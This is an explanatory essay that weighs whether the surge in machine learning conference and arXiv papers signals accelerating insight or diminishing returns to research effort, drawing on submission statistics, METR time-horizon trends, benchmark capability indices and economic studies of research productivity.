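# Does the surge in machine learning papers reflect accelerating insight or diminishing returns to research effort?

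## How fast machine learning papers are multiplying and what a paper count can show

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a system learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. Researchers share their work mainly at large annual conferences, where other researchers review each paper and the organisers accept roughly a quarter, and on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators screen papers but do not peer-review them. Both have grown for decades, and much faster recently. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions to its main track, about twice as many as in 2025 and 24 times as many as in 2015.

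People who follow the field disagree about what this growth means. Researchers may be finding things out faster, each advance may now take more research than the last, or the number of papers may no longer be related to either. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve, especially once AI systems do much of the research, depend on how much progress a given amount of research produces. The growth in papers is the most visible evidence people cite on that question.

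### The size of the surge

Besides ICML, the largest machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (on neural information processing systems) and ICLR (on learning representations). The proceedings of the first NeurIPS, in 1987, contained 90 papers. The 2026 main track has 7,896, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a field report from the cloud computing company Nebius.

Most of the other figures below come from the conference organisers, in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026) fact sheets, and the ICLR chairs' retrospective on their 2026 review. The earlier ICML figures are second-hand, from *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* on the tracking site Paper Copilot and from the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*.

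| Conference and year | Submissions | Accepted | Accepted share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | – | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2026 | – | 7,896 | – | Sokolov and Kogan |
| ICML 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26.0% | *International Conference on Machine Learning* |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% | Paper Copilot |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | ICML |
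| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% | ICLR |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | ICLR |

Submissions to ICML grew almost twelvefold in the decade to 2025, doubling about every 2.8 years, and then doubled in a single year. ICLR's grew by 68% between 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS submissions grew more slowly from 2020 to 2025, doubling about every four years, but the number of accepted papers then rose by half in one year. The figure for accepted papers is approximate, since Sokolov and Kogan's count for ICML is 200 lower than ICML's own.

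An acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 27.4% of all 19,525 valid submissions, but authors withdrew 5,042 of those before a decision, and the organisers removed 779 for breaking rules. Among the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, the committee accepted 38.9%.

The number of accepted papers may not measure progress much better than the number of submissions, even though reviewers screen out weak papers. In the ICML rows, the accepted share hardly moved while submissions rose 24-fold. Either the average quality of submissions stayed almost constant through that growth, or committees accept roughly the best quarter of whatever arrives. If the second is even partly true, the number of accepted papers mostly follows the number of submissions and adds little independent information. However, NeurIPS's chairs maintain that their 2025 decisions met the standard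 of earlier years and that lack of space played a negligible role. ICLR's accepted share also fell by more than four points as submissions jumped.

arXiv's totals show a similar change of pace. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took two. The October 2026 total was higher still, at 42,152, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported.

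These totals cover every subject on arXiv, not just machine learning. As a rough indication of the field's part in them, the scientist and blogger Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. The whole archive only doubled, so that category's share must have at least tripled. But machine learning researchers also use other categories, and some of the growth may come from authors labeling the same kind of work differently.

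### More people, or more papers from each

The number of papers equals the number of authors times the average number of papers per author, divided by the average number of authors per paper. The count can therefore rise because more people enter the field, because each person signs more papers, or because teams shrink. The conferences' fact sheets include the numbers of papers, reviewers and attendees but not the number of distinct authors, so there is only indirect evidence of how much each source contributes.

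The field gained people over the long run. NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and about 26,400 registrants in 2025, according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet. Attendance is a poor guide to growth from one year to the next because it depends too much on where a conference takes place. ICLR's attendance fell from 11,137 to 9,954 in 2026 while its submissions rose sharply, and ICML's went from a little over 8,000 to nearly 22,800.

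The number of reviewers is a better sign of how many experienced researchers there are, because conferences increasingly draft reviewers from among the authors. ICLR had 18,325 reviewers in 2025 and 21,674 in 2026, an 18% rise, while submissions rose 68%. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, also write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions are growing exponentially while the pool of good reviewers is growing much more slowly.

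Newcomers explain part of this gap. When ICLR's chairs set out their submission rules for 2027, they reported that about 20% of the 2026 submissions, some 3,900 papers, had no author on the reviewing committee. Even if there had been no such papers in 2025, this group would account for only about half of the 7,922-paper increase between the two years.

The other half came from papers with at least one committee member among the authors. Those papers must have increased by about 35% or more, while the committee (reviewers and area chairs) grew by about 22%. ICLR's figures therefore suggest that experienced researchers each put their names on at least roughly 10% more papers in 2026 than in 2025. This is consistent with the sharp rise Boboris describes in monthly submissions per author at open archives generally.

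The ICLR chairs point out that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantive part in research, and ICML's twelvefold growth over a decade supports this. Most likely, new people drove most of the growth until a year or two ago, and an increase in papers per person has since added to it.

### Effort, output or neither

A paper count can serve as a measure of research effort. Somebody has to choose a problem, run experiments and write up the results, so more papers ordinarily mean more working hours and more computing power. The measure is crude, because a paper by one person and a paper by forty each add one to the total. Sokolov and Kogan found that 7% of NeurIPS papers in 2026 had ten or more authors, compared with 14% at ICLR. Among papers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, the shares were 21% at NeurIPS and 42%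 at ICLR.

The same paper can also count as output, since it reports a finding that reviewers judged correct and significant. But ICLR's chairs call judgements of significance entirely subjective and say that the true impact of research often becomes clear only years later. A paper count gives the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the same weight as any other paper from that year.

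The number of papers may be a poor measure of both research effort and insight. If manuscripts become easier to produce, or if authors divide one project into several papers, the count rises with no change in the work done or in what anyone learned. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by ICML's programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports rising concern about submissions that do not necessarily advance the field. Resubmission also inflates submission totals, because a paper that one conference rejects often goes to the next and is counted at both. On the other hand, paper counts leave out research that companies keep to themselves.

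### Research productivity and the idea production function

Economists who study innovation define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by research input. Research input is whatever a study counts as effort, such as papers, researchers, spending or computing power. If a technology improves by the same percentage every year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

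An idea production function is an equation that relates the pace of progress to research input and to what researchers have already found. The standard form goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI, it might be the performance developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the pace of progress, or how much A rises per unit of time. R is research input. The constant δ (delta) is a positive number that sets the overall scale, and it matters less than the other two symbols.

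λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. It lies between 0 and 1 and governs how much a doubling of parallel effort raises the pace of progress. At λ = 1 twice the effort gives twice the pace. At λ = 0.5 twice the effort raises the pace by only 41%, because some teams run experiments that other teams are also running. The name can mislead: the smaller λ is, the heavier the loss.

β (beta) is idea difficulty, or how strongly past progress makes the next proportional gain harder to achieve. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

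(dA/dt)/A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

With research input held fixed, each doubling of the technology divides the growth rate by 2^β. At β = 1 the growth rate halves with each doubling, and at β = 0.5 it falls by about 29%. Growth slows, as Tadepalli puts it, because researchers can find each idea only once. For example, AI developers have already made two comparatively easy gains, by removing duplicate text from the web pages they train language models on and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

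Research productivity can therefore fall because of crowding (when λ is below 1), because easy ideas get used up (when β is above 0), or both. To keep the technology growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so every doubling of the technology requires β/λ doublings of research input. The inverse of this ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort, or the number of doublings of the technology per doubling of cumulative research input. Estimates of r for AI are still very uncertain.

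Whether R stands for papers or anything else, the equation uses a single total, so enough weak research can always replace strong research. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Counting papers relies on the same assumption, because a conference's weakest submission counts as much as its best.

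### One set of figures, three readings

A hypothetical field publishes 1,000 papers in its first year. Its annual output doubles every two years, reaching 8,000 papers six years later, while its technology doubles every year.

| | First year | Six years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published in the year | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
| Level of the technology at the start of the year | 1 | 64 | 64 times |
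| Doublings of the technology in the year | 1 | 1 | none |
| Doublings per 1,000 papers | 1 | 1/8 | one eighth |
| Rise in the level during the year | 1 | 64 | 64 times |
| Rise in the level per 1,000 papers | 1 | 8 | 8 times |

On one view, insight is accelerating. Researchers learn more each year than the year before, and the growing number of papers reflects this. Supporters of this view treat papers as output and point to the bottom half of the table, where the technology gained 1 unit in the first year and 64 units six years later, and even the gain per paper grew eightfold. Many of the extra papers may also report findings that a single index of the technology leaves out, such as uses in medicine or chemistry. The argument is weak because it depends on the choice of unit. Tadepalli notes that the technology level has no natural units, and if progress is counted in doublings instead,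 it did not accelerate over the same six years.

The second view is that research effort is meeting diminishing returns, so each advance takes more research than the last. This view treats papers as an input, and the relevant row is doublings per 1,000 papers. The field now needs 8,000 papers to make the progress it once made with 1,000, which means research productivity has fallen to an eighth of its earlier level.

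In the idea production function, three doublings of input and six doublings of the technology give r = 6/3 = 2, provided that input had long been growing at the same pace. Many pairs of λ and β would produce exactly these figures, so growth totals alone cannot show how much effort is duplicated or how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, no effort is wasted and ideas get harder to find quickly. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, much of the new effort is duplication and ideas get harder to find more slowly. In this example r is well above 1 even though productivity collapsed. Returns diminish in the sense that each doubling of the technology takes more papers than the one before, yet each doubling of effort still yields two doublings of the technology.

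According to the third view, paper counts no longer track progress, because what it takes to produce a paper and what a paper contains are no longer constant. Someone who holds this view accepts that the technology doubles every year but sets aside the eightfold rise in papers. Suppose the field has twice as many researchers as before, each doing the same amount of work but spreading it over four times as many papers. Then real input only doubled, research productivity halved, and r is 6. If the decisive input was instead computing power and unpublished work inside companies, and this grew 64-fold, then productivity fell to one sixty-fourth and r is 1, even though the paper count is the same.

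## The view that insight is accelerating

The strongest evidence for accelerating insight is what AI systems can now do, not the number of papers about them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, comes close to stating this view. AI has recently improved faster than before, and Davidson thinks part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, not from more research effort. Davidson's example is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. If Davidson is right, each doubling of research input yielded more progress than expected, though only a little more if AI's own contribution to research explains most of the speed-up.

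Some economists make the weaker claim that, in research generally, ideas are no harder to find than they were in the 1970s. If they are right, that would remove a common reason for expecting a slowdown, though it would not amount to acceleration.

### The length of task AI can complete

One of the best-known measures of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

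P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, require no background knowledge of a project, and have results that a computer can score, so the horizon does not show that an agent can do whatever a person does in two hours. METR compares the tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer. GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

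METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The last column below shows the new doubling times as yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

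The horizon doubled faster in the later periods. A constant percentage growth rate would give the same doubling time in every row, so progress accelerated even when measured in doublings.

The trend continued into 2026. In January the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. However, the estimate's 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

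METR's next update, in November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of the release by Newsroom America, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

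#### How far the speed-up depends on the units

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

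This weakens the evidence for acceleration, because the leading models passed through the easy stretch just when the trend seemed to speed up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the easy stretch probably does not explain the whole speed-up.

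Errors in the human task times matter less for the trend than for any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The choice of statistical model affects the horizons of recent systems most. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering some recent horizons by up to 20%.

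A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside test suites. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the growth rates would match, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Five months is a short period, but some of the acceleration may be specific to tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check.

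### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a longer record by combining many of them. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

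score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, if A beats B on an easy benchmark and C beats A on a hard one, all three can be placed on the same scale.

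Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The equation contains no dates, so it does not assume the steady upward trend they found.

They then tested whether the pace had changed. The best-fitting break came in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. This fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average.

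Growth in the time horizon sped up in the same year, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two measures are not independent, because both draw heavily on coding, mathematics and other work with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most.

Epoch AI now updates this scale continuously as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its later analysis also finds that the pace roughly doubled in 2024. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the change was at first specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

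METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that second break. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. In nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

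An idea that permanently doubles the pace of progress is a major insight, and it supports Davidson's point that progress became easier. But if each laboratory gets that gain only once, the pace levels off until someone finds another such idea.

#### A later jump in pretraining

Progress on another measure, perplexity, accelerated later and by more. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the logarithm of perplexity for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same held-out sample from the company's own code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

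This measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning. This omission would explain why the 2024 speed-up in benchmark scores hardly appears in OpenAI's perplexity figures. It also means that the 2026 jump needs an explanation other than reasoning.

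In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and quickly applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power. In that case, the slow and fast periods should be considered together, and the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much the underlying research sped up. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

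### Open problems in mathematics

Benchmarks consist mostly of questions that somebody has already answered. Open mathematical problems are a harder test, because their solutions cannot be in a model's training data.

In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The algorithm's number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

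These results are insight in the ordinary sense, and they show that AI research is producing something of value that neither paper counts nor capability indexes measure. They are weaker evidence about the rate of progress in machine learning itself. Proofs can also be checked step by step, so success in mathematics does not contradict METR's finding that models lag on matters of judgment.

### How much of the gain comes from compute

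AI systems can improve without new ideas if developers train them with more computing power. The computing power used for training has grown enormously since 2019, so a rising time horizon does not by itself show that researchers are learning faster.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. According to Tadepalli, it attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to algorithmic progress and the rest to compute. Tadepalli's own calculations allow for an algorithmic share between 31% and 71%.

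Ho and colleagues made a similar split on their capability scale, and their method shows where the uncertainty comes from. They write capability as:

C = k·log F + b

F is the compute used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. The models in each generation share the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. This let them subtract the contribution of compute from each model's capability and see how fast the remainder, b, rose among the leading models.

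The algorithmic part of capability rose by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total growth of 0.55 units. That share is close to the 46% for the time horizon. But the three Llama generations gave quite different values of k, and the plausible range for the algorithmic part runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

Applying the 46% share to METR's trend since 2023 gives a rough estimate that, with compute held fixed, the horizon would have doubled about every 285 days instead of every 131. Tadepalli's range for the share gives between 185 and 423 days. On the central estimate, algorithmic progress alone would have more than doubled the horizon each year.

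The evidence for acceleration is weaker than the evidence for growth. Both splits give a single average for the whole period, so neither shows whether the algorithmic part sped up. The timing of the 2024 break suggests that a new idea caused it, because every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer a question. Both splits count only training compute, so gains from this extra compute can look like better algorithms.

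Compute also contributes indirectly, because researchers need it to run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in their model that investment in compute leads to algorithmic progress. Some of the 46% may therefore depend on hardware. Better methods probably account for about half of the growth in capability, but it is still unclear how much of that half comes from more productive research and how much from more experiments and more researchers.

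### Ideas per research dollar

The economists' argument directly compares output with research input, but for the whole US economy, not for AI. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk makes this argument in reply to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who inferred the supply of ideas from productivity growth and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. The essay objects that a good idea raises productivity only if a firm sells it and others adopt it. If farmers do not buy a better seed, crop yields stay flat even though the research succeeded.

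The essay's main evidence is *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), in which Teresa Fort and colleagues linked census records of US firms to patent filings and calculated how many patents each firm obtained per dollar of research and development (R&D). The average firm's ratio has risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the rise could be noise, but the data show no sign of the steep fall that Bloom's account predicts.

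More patents per dollar could just mean more trivial patents, so Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977, but the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. The essay concludes that firms still invent as well as ever but earn less from it, because markets have become worse at shifting business towards the most productive firms.

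Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang reach a similar conclusion about research, without relying on patents, in *The Rising Returns to R&D: Ideas Are Not Getting Harder to Find* (2025). They used Census Bureau data on US manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how strongly a firm's productivity responds to its R&D. Both the percentage response and the return on an extra dollar rose sharply. They attribute slow growth in the whole economy to new technology making rivals' technology obsolete faster than before, which shortens the time each firm benefits from its gains.

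The patent evidence has the same weakness as paper counts, since it treats the number of documents as the number of ideas. Fort and colleagues also measure how many inventions a given amount of research produces, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure how much percentage growth it produces. Patents per dollar can therefore hold steady while each patent adds less growth. The breakthrough test does not rule this out, because it measures a patent's influence on later patents and not the size of the improvement.

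Weak competition between firms may hide the gains from research in the wider economy, as the economists argue, but this explanation does not carry over easily to AI. A new training method can raise a benchmark score before anyone sells it, so the gain shows up even if competition is weak. If AI research needs ever more effort to keep capability growing at the same rate, the more likely causes are duplicated work and ideas that are harder to find.

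## The view that research effort is meeting diminishing returns

AI can keep improving quickly even if each improvement takes more research than the last. People who think this is happening usually start with older technologies, which have decades of data on both progress and research spending. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) brought much of that data together in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that research productivity had fallen steeply almost everywhere they looked, and that progress continued because research effort kept growing.

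### How to count researchers and ideas

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in "effective researchers" rather than by headcount. They divide R&D spending by the average pay of university graduates, which gives the number of people the money could hire if all of it went on wages. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the method with an imaginary industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

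Unlike a paper count, this measure covers equipment and materials as well as people, and gives less weight to weaker researchers as long as employers pay them less.

Their yardstick for progress comes from a common assumption in growth economics, that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year:

(dA/dt)/A = α·S

A is the level of the technology, S is the number of effective researchers, and α is research productivity. The equation is the idea production function with λ set to 1 and β set to 0. If α is constant, a subsidy that permanently adds researchers also permanently raises the growth rate.

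To test for diminishing returns, Bloom, Jones and colleagues count each equal percentage gain as one idea. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, they call this a convenient definition and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

They focused on single industries because national totals can be misleading. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the total number of researchers can rise even if the number working on each product, and the pace at which each product improves, stay the same.

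### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a regularity known as Moore's law. This is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year (ln 2 divided by 2). Between 1971 and 2014, the number of effective researchers working on chips rose 18-fold while the pace of improvement stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell to one eighteenth of its starting level. Spread over 43 years, the annual decline is:

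ln(18)/43 = 2.89/43 ≈ 0.067

Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity in chipmaking fell by 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so chip companies had to double their research effort each decade to keep up the same pace of improvement.

The estimated fall in chip research productivity depends on which spending is included. It is eightfold using the narrowest measure of the whole industry's chip research and 26-fold using the broadest. Using Intel's spending alone, it is 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Assumptions about researchers' pay matter less. In an online appendix, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) let pay grow one percentage point a year faster than in their main estimates, and the annual decline for chips shrank from 6.8% to 5.8%.

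The calculation also assumes that researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Bloom and colleagues argue that the wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits and that there is no agreed better value for λ. Setting λ to 0.5 would reduce the 18-fold fall in productivity to about fourfold (the square root of 18), still a large decline.

### Farms, medicine and firms

The other cases vary widely, as these figures from the working paper show.

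| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Idea difficulty (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 1/18 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 1/52 | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2 times | about 1/4 | 3.7 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times | about 1.7 times | −0.9 |
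| Breast cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16 times | 1/23 | – |
| Sales of US public companies | three decades | 3.8 times | 1/9 | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23 times | 1/41 | 3.4 |

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, although their research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of the number of transistors, compared with less than a third of a doubling of the economy's productivity for research as a whole.

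Productivity in chip research fell so fast because companies expanded that research so fast. Bloom and colleagues attribute the expansion to the enormous demand for better chips. Machine learning is also growing quickly, so its progress per researcher could fall steeply over the years even if new ideas are comparatively easy to find.

The medical cases in Bloom and colleagues' study are the most relevant to paper counts because they measure research effort by publications. They measure progress by years of life saved. Between 1975 and 2006, the productivity of cancer research fell by a factor of 1.2 if all cancer publications count as effort, but by a factor of 4.8 if only clinical trial reports count, because trials grew 14-fold and publications as a whole only 3.5-fold. The choice of which papers to count therefore changed the result fourfold, and machine learning has no obvious equivalent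 of a clinical trial that would settle that choice.

Research productivity does not always fall steadily. In cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped. The number of new drugs approved per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that the overall fall from 1970 to 2014 was fivefold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is young enough that its ideas could still be getting easier to find.

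The evidence from firms is broader but weaker. Bloom and colleagues measured innovation by growth in sales, employment, stock market value and revenue per worker, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to research. On average, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, so a firm needed about 15 times as many researchers to produce the same growth as 30 years earlier. Clancy notes that Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern in Germany and China.

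### The test on machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, applied a similar method to machine learning, using 93 benchmarks in computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items). According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured research input in each area as the number of different people who had published papers on the topic, and progress as the improvement in benchmark scores, such as accuracy at classifying a standard set of images. Computer vision had 56 such measures.

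The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. The other two areas showed the same pattern. Besiroglu put the decline in research productivity at between 4% and 26%. This is almost certainly a yearly rate, since a tenfold rise in researchers with no faster progress means productivity fell by about 90% in total, or roughly 21% a year if the growth took a decade.

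Besiroglu also tried to separate the causes and estimated a strong duplication effect, meaning that extra researchers added much less than their numbers would suggest. But researchers also gained from being able to build on earlier results. If this is right, much of the loss came from too many people trying similar things at once, and less from a shortage of ideas.

The method has two weak points. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains on an old benchmark shrink regardless of the supply of ideas. A count of authors also leaves out computing power, which grew rapidly during those years. Including it would make the fall in productivity larger, because the same progress would have taken even more input.

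The dissertation predates ChatGPT and the reasoning models that seem to have sped up progress in 2024. A rough comparison suggests that progress per paper has held up better since then. Submissions to NeurIPS rose 2.3-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the yearly gain on Ho and colleagues' capability scale nearly doubled in 2024. If the pace had been steady before that, progress per submission fell by only about 15% in five years. But spending on computing power grew much faster than submissions, so progress per dollar must have fallen by more.

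### The burden of knowledge

One possible reason for falling productivity is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new, which economists call the burden of knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones made this case in 2009, using evidence that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. As knowledge accumulates, each person either studies for longer or specialises more narrowly, and specialists need more collaborators to cover the same ground.

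*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) looked for signs of diminishing returns in 5,186 AI papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, and in 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations each. Between 1983 and 2023, the average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and they rose faster among the arXiv papers. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

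These trends fit the burden of knowledge, but they have other plausible causes. A commenter on Harrison's post pointed out that graduate students now have to produce more papers than they used to, and that they can do this partly by signing each other's work. Customs about how many references a paper should have may also have changed. Harrison accepted that cultural explanations were possible and called the results a weak update on a fairly strong prior belief. That belief rests partly on patents, where teams have also grown even though academic customs do not apply.

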